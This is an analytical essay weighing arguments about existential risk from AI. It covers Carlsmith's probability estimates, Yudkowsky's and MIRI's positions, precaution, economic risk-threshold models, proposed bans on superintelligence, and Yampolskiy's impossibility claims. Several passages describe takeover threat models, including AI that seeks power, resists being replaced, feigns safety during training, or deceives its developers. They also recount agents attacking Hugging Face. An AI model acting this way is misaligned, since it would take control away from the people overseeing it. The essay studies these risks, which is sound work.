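Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its vocabulary. Its central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Almost any final goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself, to keep its goals from changing, and to acquire resources and better technology. Later writers usually call this instrumental convergence.
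3. The first superintelligence might gain a large enough lead to shape the future alone.
4. Unless people solve the control problem first, its goals will probably leave no room for humanity.

Only the last step is about control, and Bostrom spent much of the book on methods that might make it false. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes a 2015 talk in which Bostrom doubted that anyone could confine a superintelligence forever. Bostrom proposed building one that would still be safe after it escaped, because it shared human values. So although he accepted that confinement would eventually fail, he didn't conclude that catastrophe was unavoidable.

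### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a version of the argument precise enough for people to assign probabilities to it. He asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI will seek power that nobody intended it to have and so cause an existential catastrophe. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

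Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that every premise so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek unintended power than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
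| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The middle three rows involve control. People could avoid the catastrophe by building safe systems, by refusing to deploy unsafe ones, or by stopping the damage before it becomes permanent, and Carlsmith estimated how likely they are to fail at each. He thought developers might remove much of the problem by selecting against visible power-seeking during training, and that ordinary testing would reveal many faults. But a system might pretend to be safe, and a company might release one of doubtful safety because it feared a rival would.

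He was unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new figures for the separate premises. He also noted that catastrophes could happen in ways the six premises don't cover.

A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version Carlsmith posted online, objected that giving disaster a 5% chance means being about 95% sure it won't happen, which the reader called "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith had the same worry, and in an appendix he restated his argument as a list of reasons why things would go well.

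### What a proof of impossibility would add to 5%

Carlsmith distinguished two standards that closely match the two formulas for control. Faulty objectives never cause a *fully aligned* system to misbehave, on any input that the laws of physics allow. In his example, the system would have to behave well even if an asteroid, a nuclear bomb and a bolt of lightning hit the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond. A *practically aligned* system need only meet this standard on the inputs it will in fact receive. Nobody knows all of these in advance, so people can only estimate how likely a system is to be practically aligned.

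He regarded it as a red flag if a system would seize power in some possible circumstances, even ones that never arose. But he concluded that "it's practical alignment that we care about". His 40% figure is about practical alignment, and he already expected full alignment to be very difficult. A proof that nobody can build a fully aligned system would therefore barely change his estimate.

Suppose that somebody proved something much stronger than any of the existing theorems, namely that the alignment premise in the third row is true. Its probability would rise from 40% to 100%, and the product would become

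$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 1 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 12.8\%.$$

| What becomes certain | Product |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Carlsmith's figures) | 5.1% |
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 7.9% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 12.8% |
| Both of these | 19.8% |
| All three premises about control, but nothing else | 49.4% |

So by these figures, the proof would make catastrophe two and a half times as likely, but still unlikely. Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise version of the argument gives almost the same result, about 13%. Even if people were certain to fail at all three opportunities for control, the product would be just under a half, because Carlsmith thought that APS systems might not be feasible by 2070 and that there might be little reason to build them.

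The calculation holds the other probabilities fixed, which is unrealistic. If everyone knew that safe systems were nearly impossible to build, some companies and governments would become more careful about deployment. Others might deploy dangerous systems anyway, since they would have no safer alternative. The product could therefore be higher or lower than 12.8%.

### The odds that Yudkowsky would accept

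Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, but his argument does not rely on a strict standard of safety. At the outset of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, he says that he is not asking for provable alignment or absolute certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some crucial task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

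In the formula for sufficient control, that amounts to setting $\varepsilon$ at one half, where the harm is a billion deaths. Yampolskiy would set it at zero. The two differ greatly on how much risk to accept, but both expect people to fail to meet their standards.

Yudkowsky thinks that almost all the difficulty lies in getting the risk of extinction below near-certainty, and that anyone who managed this could probably bring it under 5% with only slightly more effort. He doesn't think a 50% risk would be a good outcome.

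Yudkowsky also denies that alignment is impossible in principle. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to the ReLU, the simple unit that replaced a more fragile one in neural networks after decades of research. Yampolskiy's 2022 paper quotes an older passage in which Yudkowsky separates two meanings of "impossible". One is "mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms", and the other is "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky says he has only ever used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy, who wants to establish impossibility in the first sense, quotes him to mark the difference.

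Yudkowsky assumes that people have to succeed at controlling AI on their first critical try. Developers can train and correct an AI only while its mistakes are survivable, so they have to hope that its good behaviour carries over to a much more capable system. If it doesn't, nobody survives to learn from the failure. He thinks people would find out which methods work if they had a century and unlimited retries.

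In his view, people can't wait, because computing power and know-how keep spreading. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same. For the same reason, he is unimpressed by systems that are safe because they are weak. A sponge is safe, he remarks, but building one doesn't stop another company from building something dangerous. This objection also applies to the gatekeepers and restricted designs that the impossibility theorems don't rule out, because even if they work perfectly, other developers may still be free to do without them.

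Neither Carlsmith's position nor Yudkowsky's depends on a theorem. They disagree mainly about how much people can learn from smaller failures. Carlsmith expects warning shots, and he gives humanity a 60% chance of keeping or recovering its power even after misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only once AI is capable enough for them to be fatal. He suggests that about half of them will first appear after AI systems start deceiving their developers, though he offers this as a guess for someone who knows nothing else about their order.

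### "Not on track"

MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a similar case in *The Problem* (2024). It argues that AI won't stop at human ability, and that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, according to MIRI, but an aggressive enough policy response could still prevent the catastrophe.

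The premise about control is that the AI's goals will very likely be wrong. MIRI makes this conditional, expecting human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, state a similar condition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although the title omits it.

"Very likely" is enough for MIRI's conclusion. If there is a 90% chance that a superintelligence pursues goals and a 90% chance that those goals are wrong, and wrong goals are always fatal, then building a superintelligence has an 81% chance of killing everyone. If the only uncertainty were whether the goals are wrong, extinction would be more likely than not once the chance of wrong goals passed one half. MIRI has to defend a high probability, which is hard, but it doesn't have to show that good goals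 are unattainable.

Other people who fear extinction put the premise in similar words. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert opinion and describes an "extinction doctrine", whose core thesis is that people are not on track to have methods for controlling superintelligence by the time they build it. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. He added that his field had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. People who are not on track to control superintelligence might still find a way with more time, more money or a better idea.

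### An argument that ends in certainty

The philosopher Leonard Dung states his argument as a deduction, which makes it look as if it needs stronger premises. He argues that by 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, and that if they can build it, they will. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it won't try to do what its designers want. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity and succeed.

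Dung uses "capable" to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried. The last step is true by definition, because an AI that people could stop wouldn't count as capable. People's ability to stop an AI matters mainly to the claim that a capable one is feasible.

Dung invites readers to give each premise a probability. If each of the five premises, counting the last, is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is at least 59% likely. For the argument to make the conclusion more likely than not, the premises have to average about 87%. If the last premise is certain by definition, the other four have to average about 84%.

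He expects misaligned AI partly because many companies and states may eventually be able to build capable systems, and all of them would have to get alignment right the first time. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so at least one failure would be likely. Real developers share methods, so their results would not be independent, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. But the example shows how a group can be likely to lose control of AI even if control is possible for every member.

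### Losing control without a catastrophe

A proof that nobody can control superintelligence would not show that it will cause a catastrophe. People can't control the weather either, and it hasn't ended civilisation. An argument for catastrophe also needs a premise about what the AI will do.

Bostrom describes an uncontained AI that is harmless because it wants what people want. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because its objectives are faulty, supplies one town and not another during certain storms. People in the town without electricity may suffer badly, and the designers didn't intend this, but the AI doesn't threaten humanity because it isn't trying to gain power or to stop anyone from replacing it.

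Instrumental convergence is meant to fill this gap. In Carlsmith's version, if a strategically aware AI makes plans in pursuit of faulty objectives, we should by default expect it to seek power on at least some inputs, because power helps with almost any objective. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The agents were rewarded only for hiding and finding, but they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple. The trainers also weren't trying to discourage this behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could have.

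An AI that seeks power may also fail to get it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted for days before anyone noticed, and people regained control. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the number of people who would die if an AI did take over as a separate question, which depends partly on whether killing many people would help the AI gain or keep power. Permanent disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Carlsmith put the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%, although he admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much.

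Yampolskiy's conclusion that advanced AI can't be fully controlled therefore supports a prediction of extinction only when combined with premises like these. Without them, it is a reason not to build such AI only if stakes this high require certainty that it is safe.

### Catastrophe with AI under control

A catastrophe doesn't require uncontrollable AI either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents AGI as a dilemma. If AGI's goals conflict with human goals, it may disempower humanity. If it does what people want, whoever controls it may have far more power than any technology gives anyone today, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power.

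Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country or company with superintelligence to overwhelm all the others. They assume that the operators can keep the superintelligence under control. Successful control could therefore lead to disaster for the losing countries. A breakthrough in control would reduce the danger that the extinction doctrine describes, but it might increase the danger of domination.

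People could also lose their influence gradually. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes researchers who argue that steady progress in AI could disempower humanity without any coordinated power-seeking. People would matter less as machines outcompeted them in work, decision-making, art and companionship. This might happen even if each machine did exactly what its owner asked.

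Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so it doesn't cover the total danger from AI. Proof that every AI system was perfectly controllable could reduce his estimate to zero without reducing the danger from those scenarios.

### Bans that can end and bans that can't

Impossibility matters more to people's proposals for dealing with AI than to their forecasts. In October 2025, scientists, politicians, faith leaders and other public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The British peer Lord Hunt writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that they wanted the ban to last until there was scientific consensus that the work could be done safely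 and controllably, and strong public support for it.

Supporters of this ban only have to believe that nobody has yet shown how to achieve control and that the danger is great enough to justify waiting. They don't have to believe that control is impossible, and could consistently sign even if they thought researchers had a 90% chance of solving the problem within twenty years.

But when the ban could end depends on what "safely" means. If it means that the chance of disaster is acceptably low, research could eventually meet that standard. If it means certainty about how a superintelligence will behave in the real world, a consensus will probably never form, because even a correct proof depends on a model of the world that may be wrong. The ban would then become permanent, although its supporters meant it to be temporary.

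Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, goes further than the Statement. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he writes that the only solution is an international prohibition, because there is "no technical solution in sight" and AI's abilities are growing much faster than research into controlling them. Those reasons would justify a ban for as long as they remained true. To justify a permanent ban, he would have to add that no solution will ever be found, or that people should not build superintelligence even if they could control it. The second claim is about how people should live, so no theorem about computers could prove or refute it.

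In September 2026 Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing to reduce the threat. That is hard to reconcile with the reason he gave in Persuasion, that abilities are outrunning safety research. Slowing them down should give the research time to catch up. His claim would be true if extra time could never improve the chances of control, which comes close to saying that control is impossible. It would also be true if developers wasted the time, as he may well expect.

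He also describes superintelligence as AI that no human can control. If that is part of its definition, the case for banning it is easy to make, but regulators would have to work out in advance which systems the ban covers, since it would not cover a very capable system that people could control. The question is now practical because lawmakers are proposing bans, as *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports. The MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Britain that September, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States.

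### When more safety research would be pointless

The claim that more safety research can't help most clearly needs an impossibility result, and a very strong one. Suppose that research reduces the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe from 10% to 1%. Both figures are consistent with the theorems because neither is zero, yet the research would prevent, on average, nine catastrophes in every hundred such cases. Showing that the research was pointless would require either a proof that nothing people learn could lower the probability at all, or a defense of the view that no improvement short of certainty counts.

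As Yampolskiy says, computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. When it isn't, they sometimes settle for an easier problem, as the designers of the Linux verifier did.

He also studies only the hardest case, the self-improving superintelligence, and leaves average and easy cases to future work. He reasons, plausibly, that anyone who could control this system could control simpler ones. But even if nobody can control it, people may still be able to control the systems they build next year. He argues that progress will eventually force people to face the hardest case. If he is right, research on easier systems would still give people more time, and he allows that it could build up a useful set of safety mechanisms.

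### What sceptics refute when they refute impossibility

People who doubt the danger sometimes make the reverse mistake. They show that an impossibility theorem doesn't apply to real AI, and then treat the prediction of catastrophe as refuted too. Let $C(D)$ mean that people can adequately control a system of design $D$, and let $D^*$ be the design that developers will actually deploy. The two claims are

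$$\forall D\;\, \neg C(D) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(\neg C(D^*)\big) \text{ is high.}$$

To refute the claim on the left, a sceptic needs only one controllable design, such as the program from the CSER researchers' reply that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. That program has almost no bearing on the claim on the right, because developers won't be deploying it, and they could build an unsafe system even if someone knew how to build a safe one.

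Yudkowsky already believes that a controllable design exists, since he imagines a textbook from the future that would contain one, so proving that it exists would not change his forecast. A sceptic would have to show that developers are likely to find such a design in time and use it. Evidence that smaller failures lead to lasting corrections would help, as would evidence that good behaviour in training carries over to more capable systems.

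Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible the sentence becomes. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also produce a vaccine against every such virus. This is a fair point about the benefits a ban would forgo. But suppose that AI is certain to either save or destroy humanity, and is nineteen times as likely to save it. The chance that it destroys humanity is then 5%, the figure Carlsmith found disturbing in 2021.

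## Whether irreversible stakes call for near-certain safety

Yampolskiy accepts no risk of extinction from AI, however small. He argues that when humanity's existence is at stake, AI that is less than 100% safe does not offer "a sufficient level of safety", and that with respect to existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety".

This no-partial-safety premise links the impossibility theorems to alarm. Without it, his readers learn only that advanced AI carries some risk.

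Yampolskiy supports the premise by saying that AI's effects, good and bad, grow with its abilities, which is a reason to think the stakes are high. He also says society won't tolerate mistakes from such machines, even if they make fewer than people do. That is a prediction about public opinion, and people do fly on aircraft whose certifiers accept a small failure rate. Neither remark shows that the acceptable risk is zero. His focus on the hardest case doesn't show this either, because it shows how bad things could get but not how likely that is.

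He quotes a passage from Yudkowsky that sets a weaker standard. Yudkowsky wrote that to prove a stable goal system impossible, someone would have to rule out even a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. A proof that stability can't be certain doesn't rule that out.

### Extinction is all or nothing, but its probability is not

The premise is true of outcomes, because humanity can't be partly extinct. But until the outcome is known, safety is a probability, which can be higher or lower. A skydiver's parachute either opens or doesn't, but she would still much rather have one that fails once in 10,000 jumps than once in ten. It also makes sense for her to pack a reserve, although the reserve can fail too.

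To find out how much risk is worth taking, suppose that building an AI system gains $B$ if it goes well and loses $L$ if it goes badly, both compared with not building it. If the probability of failure is $p$, the expected gain is

$$(1-p)B - pL = B - p(B+L),$$

which is positive when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If the loss is as large as the gain, building is worthwhile at any risk below 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the risk has to be below 1%, and if it is 999,999 times the gain, below one in a million. The threshold reaches zero only if the loss is infinitely larger than the gain. So someone who rejects all risk because extinction is so bad has to claim that extinction is infinitely bad, or else give up this way of weighing gains against losses.

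### Precaution against ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that if an action is suspected of risking severe harm to the public as a whole, nobody should take it without "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe, and that those who propose the action have to supply the evidence.

They apply this principle only to what they call ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. They think it doesn't cover small-scale nuclear power, because accidents cause local, well-studied damage that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle. They think it does cover genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and cross-breed beyond anyone's control. By the same test, it would cover a superintelligence that could take over the world but not a program that plays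 noughts and crosses.

Part of their argument is that small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. The other part applies even to a single gamble. If a harm lasts forever, they reason, its total size is infinite, so any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss. They assume that the possible gains are finite and so can't make up for this loss. In the formula above, $L$ is infinite and the threshold is zero.

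They also argue that doubt about the science is a reason for more caution. This argument doesn't depend on the harm being infinite, because the chance that the science is wrong can far exceed the risk it predicts, as with proofs about a model of the world.

### Where infinite stakes lead

If the harm is infinite, the near-certainty of safety that Taleb and colleagues ask for is not enough, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm has the same infinite expected loss as a one-in-two chance. They avoid this result by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variation, which life on Earth has survived trillions of times. That is reasonable, but it sets a threshold above zero for acceptable risk, and no such threshold is low enough if the harm is infinite.

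Taking infinite stakes literally would also rule out almost everything. Any international flight has some minute chance of carrying the first case of a pandemic that ends civilisation. Taleb and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that their principle would stop people from crossing the road, by saying that a pedestrian risks only her own life and her death doesn't spread. This is a good answer for roads but not for the flight, because a pandemic does spread.

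Refusing to build advanced AI can also carry a risk of extinction. Without it, people might still die out in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that a well-behaved superintelligence might have prevented. If extinction is infinitely bad, then building AI and not building it both have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses doesn't show which is worse. Some of AI's benefits, such as better harvests, are finite, but if losing humanity's future is an infinite loss, saving it is an infinite gain.

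Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely worse than anything else can still act consistently by choosing whichever course makes it least likely. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction this century at 3% if nobody builds superintelligence, 8% if companies race to build it, and 2% if they build it slowly and carefully. She should then favour building it slowly and carefully, since none of her options reduces the risk to zero. If her estimates made a ban the least risky option, she should favour that instead. Her rule has a serious drawback, though, because it requires her to accept any amount of poverty or tyranny in return for the slightest reduction in the risk.

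One could also defend the premise without infinities, by arguing that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent. This is a serious objection to a few companies making that decision for everyone. But drivers and power stations expose strangers to small risks every day, and few people think all of this is wrong. A plausible version of the objection would forbid imposing only those risks above a certain level, so we would still have to decide what that level should be.

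### How much risk wealth is worth

Economists have tried to work out how much risk is acceptable when the stakes are finite. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked when a society should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth.

Jones starts from what Americans appear to pay for safety, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption per person. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a yearly chance of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile if the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At a 1% yearly risk the ratio is ten, which is more than six, so people should switch the AI on, but at a 2% risk it is five, so they should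 never use it.

As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop running the AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called $\gamma$ (gamma). If $\gamma$ is 1 and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

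Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction, when people adopt the AI, so the break-even formula applies directly. With $\gamma$ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 units at today's average income and 7 with infinite wealth. If incomes would otherwise stay the same, people gain 1 unit a year if they survive and lose 6 if they go extinct, so the break-even risk is 1/7, or about 14%. But incomes would grow by 2% a year without AI, which in his model would provide half of that gain. This lowers the break-even risk to 7.1%, or to 2.6% with $\gamma$ at 3.

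Longer lives change the result far more than money does, because extra money loses its value quickly in this model while extra years don't. If the AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the threshold for $\gamma = 2$ rises from 7.1% to 30.4%.

The model can also give an acceptable risk near zero. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, and people give the distant future almost as much weight as the present, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero, because an endless future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. So whether concern for future people calls for extreme caution depends on what they stand to gain.

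Jones notes that in his models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the first is worse, and if they are right, the thresholds should be lower. He has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk, listed in the slides for his 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

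Bostrom's 2014 book did much to make people worry about superintelligence, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues for accepting very large risks. A 2023 article that Yampolskiy co-wrote had described building superintelligence as riskier than Russian roulette. Bostrom replies that it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

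His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore gains 1,360 years per person or loses 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the break-even risk is 33%.

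The 97% figure depends on Bostrom's stated assumption of a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction takes 40 years of life from each living person and nothing from anyone else. He set aside the view that also counts future generations. He notes that his 2003 paper found that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a reply apparently written by Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

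The figure also depends on how much people care about distant years. If they value each year 3% less than the year before, a common assumption in economics, Bostrom's formulas give a threshold of about 44%.

| Model | What success brings | Highest worthwhile risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 more years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| Bostrom, future years discounted by 3% a year | 1,400 more years instead of 40 | 44% |
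| Bostrom | 60 more years instead of 40 | 33% |
| Jones, $\gamma = 2$ | Infinite wealth, and lives of 200 years instead of 100 | 30% |
| Jones, $\gamma = 2$ | Infinite wealth | 7.1% |
| Jones, $\gamma = 3$ | Infinite wealth | 2.6% |
| Jones, $\gamma = 3$ | Growth of 10% a year | 1.9% |
| Jones, $\gamma = 2$ or $3$, almost no discounting | Infinite wealth | Close to 0 |

The thresholds differ so much because the models make different assumptions about what people value and what AI can deliver.

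Supporters of genetically modified crops had made an argument like Bostrom's, saying that the crops would prevent famine. Taleb and colleagues compared this to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They thought there were safer ways to feed people, such as using less maize for fuel. Whether surgery or roulette is the better comparison therefore depends partly on the alternatives. Bostrom accepts this point. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if other medical research were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%.

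### When it pays to wait

Both thresholds, Jones's and Bostrom's, come from a choice between building now and never building. People can also build later, when they may have made the system safer. If the risk is $p_0$ now and $p_1$ after a delay that costs $C$, waiting is better than building now when

$$(p_0 - p_1)(B+L) > C.$$

Suppose success is worth 100 units and failure is worth −9,900, so building the system is better than never building it only if the risk of failure is below 1%. If the risk is 0.8% today, building now has an expected value of $100 - 0.008 \times 10{,}000 = 20$. If five years of research would cut the risk to 0.3%, building then would be worth 70, minus whatever people lose by going without the system for five years. If they lose 10 units, waiting is worth 60. So building now can be better than never building and still worse than waiting.

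Conversely, if the risk fell from 3% to 2%, waiting would be better than building now, but building after the wait would still be worse than never building, because 2% is above the threshold.

Delaying superintelligence has dangers too. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord separates state risks from transition risks. A state risk builds up for as long as people stay in a dangerous condition, such as a world with large nuclear arsenals. A transition risk comes with a single change, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Waiting can reduce the transition risk, but it leaves people exposed to the state risks for longer.

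In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other dangers people face while they wait to launch it. In this kind of model, people should wait as long as another year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than a year of other dangers lowers the chance of surviving until then. If those dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, people should launch once the AI risk falls to about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who care about their own survival should take even bigger gambles.

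Bostrom's timing model replaces the danger of extinction from other causes with the ordinary deaths of people alive today. People should launch when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r},$$

where $m_0$ is a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (2.5%), $m_1$ is the chance afterwards (about 0.07%), and $r$ is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, $p^*$ is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, people should wait 9.4 years, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, they should wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3%. If it removes only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, at 50%, because the wait would cost more lives than the research saved. With a 3% discount rate, the same case calls for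 a wait of 29 years.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. A yearly death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many deaths in the early years. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, people should launch when the risk had fallen to about 6%, not 19%. For a wait of a decade or so, the true figure lies between these two, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

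Counting future people makes a much bigger difference. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all ordinary deaths, so that a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 130. If we also count a thousand future people for each person alive, a reduction of one in 130,000 is enough.

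This also changes how to read Jones's threshold of over 90%. He reached it by assuming that future generations would get longer lives only if people took the gamble now. If people can build the same technology safely fifty years later, almost all of those generations get the longer lives anyway, so a reckless launch now would risk a great deal for them with very little to gain. Jones says that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered any further. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma'*. An error in the code had hidden cases in which some pause was best, and Houlden corrected it in August 2025.

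Bostrom advises moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the system to study, so a pause of a few months or years would improve safety most at that stage. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less cooperative countries, computers might keep improving so that progress resumed with a dangerous jump, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

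He says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, but readers have taken it as a recommendation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 445*, summed it up as saying that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called it an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

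### What high stakes can justify

High stakes can justify a very low threshold for acceptable risk. Someone who thinks extinction would be a million times as bad as success would be good should refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk, even though most engineers would consider it low. High stakes can also justify delaying a system that already meets the threshold, if the delay lowers the risk enough. The case for delay is stronger than the case for a permanent ban because people can still have the benefits after a delay.

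There is also a good case for making developers prove that their systems are safe enough. If a regulator wrongly blocks a safe system, she can approve it next year, although Bostrom is right that people may die in the meantime and that temporary bans can last longer than intended. If she wrongly approves a system that kills everyone, nobody can correct the mistake. Developers also know their systems better than anyone else, and they may accept bigger risks than the public would. A company that cared only about people alive today and relied on Bostrom's model could decide to launch at a 19% risk, which someone who also cares about future generations would find outrageous.

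A lower threshold makes this proof harder to provide. In Bostrom's simulation, a developer runs a series of safety tests, and a system's chance of failing each one equals its true chance of causing a catastrophe. The tests usually expose a system with an 80% risk, but he notes that they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system with a 5% risk would pass ten tests in a row about 60% of the time. That result would be useful evidence for someone whose threshold is 50%, but almost useless to someone whose threshold is one in a million.

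High stakes can't justify a risk threshold of zero. For any finite loss, the break-even risk is above zero, and if the loss is infinite, the best anyone can do is choose the course with the smallest risk. A threshold of zero would also give developers no reason to reduce a risk they couldn't eliminate, because a company that cut its risk from 10% to one in a million would fail the standard just like a company that did nothing.

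## Control for a limited time and control forever

Yampolskiy's comparison of permanent control to perpetual motion depends on the difference between a short period and a long one. A boiler, for example, is unlikely to break down this year but likely to break down within fifty years.

Yampolskiy made the comparison when Lex Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilisation. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he first asked what timeframe Fridman meant, and Fridman suggested the next hundred years. Yampolskiy answered that control would take a "perpetual safety machine".

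The September 2026 revision of *Why They Disagree* breaks the reasoning behind his conclusion, that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, into eight premises:

1. Perpetual motion machines are physically impossible.
2. Controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building one.
3. AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will interact with their surroundings and with malevolent people.
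4. Existential risks allow no second chance.
5. Guaranteeing permanent safety is like writing the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.
6. Nobody has ever done that with complex software.
7. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for systems that modify themselves.
8. Such systems can store parts of their code elsewhere, so no guarantee about them will last.

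Language models extracted these premises from a summary of the interview. Yampolskiy didn't state the premise about the history of software, but his argument depends on it, so the models added it.

### Which premises hold up
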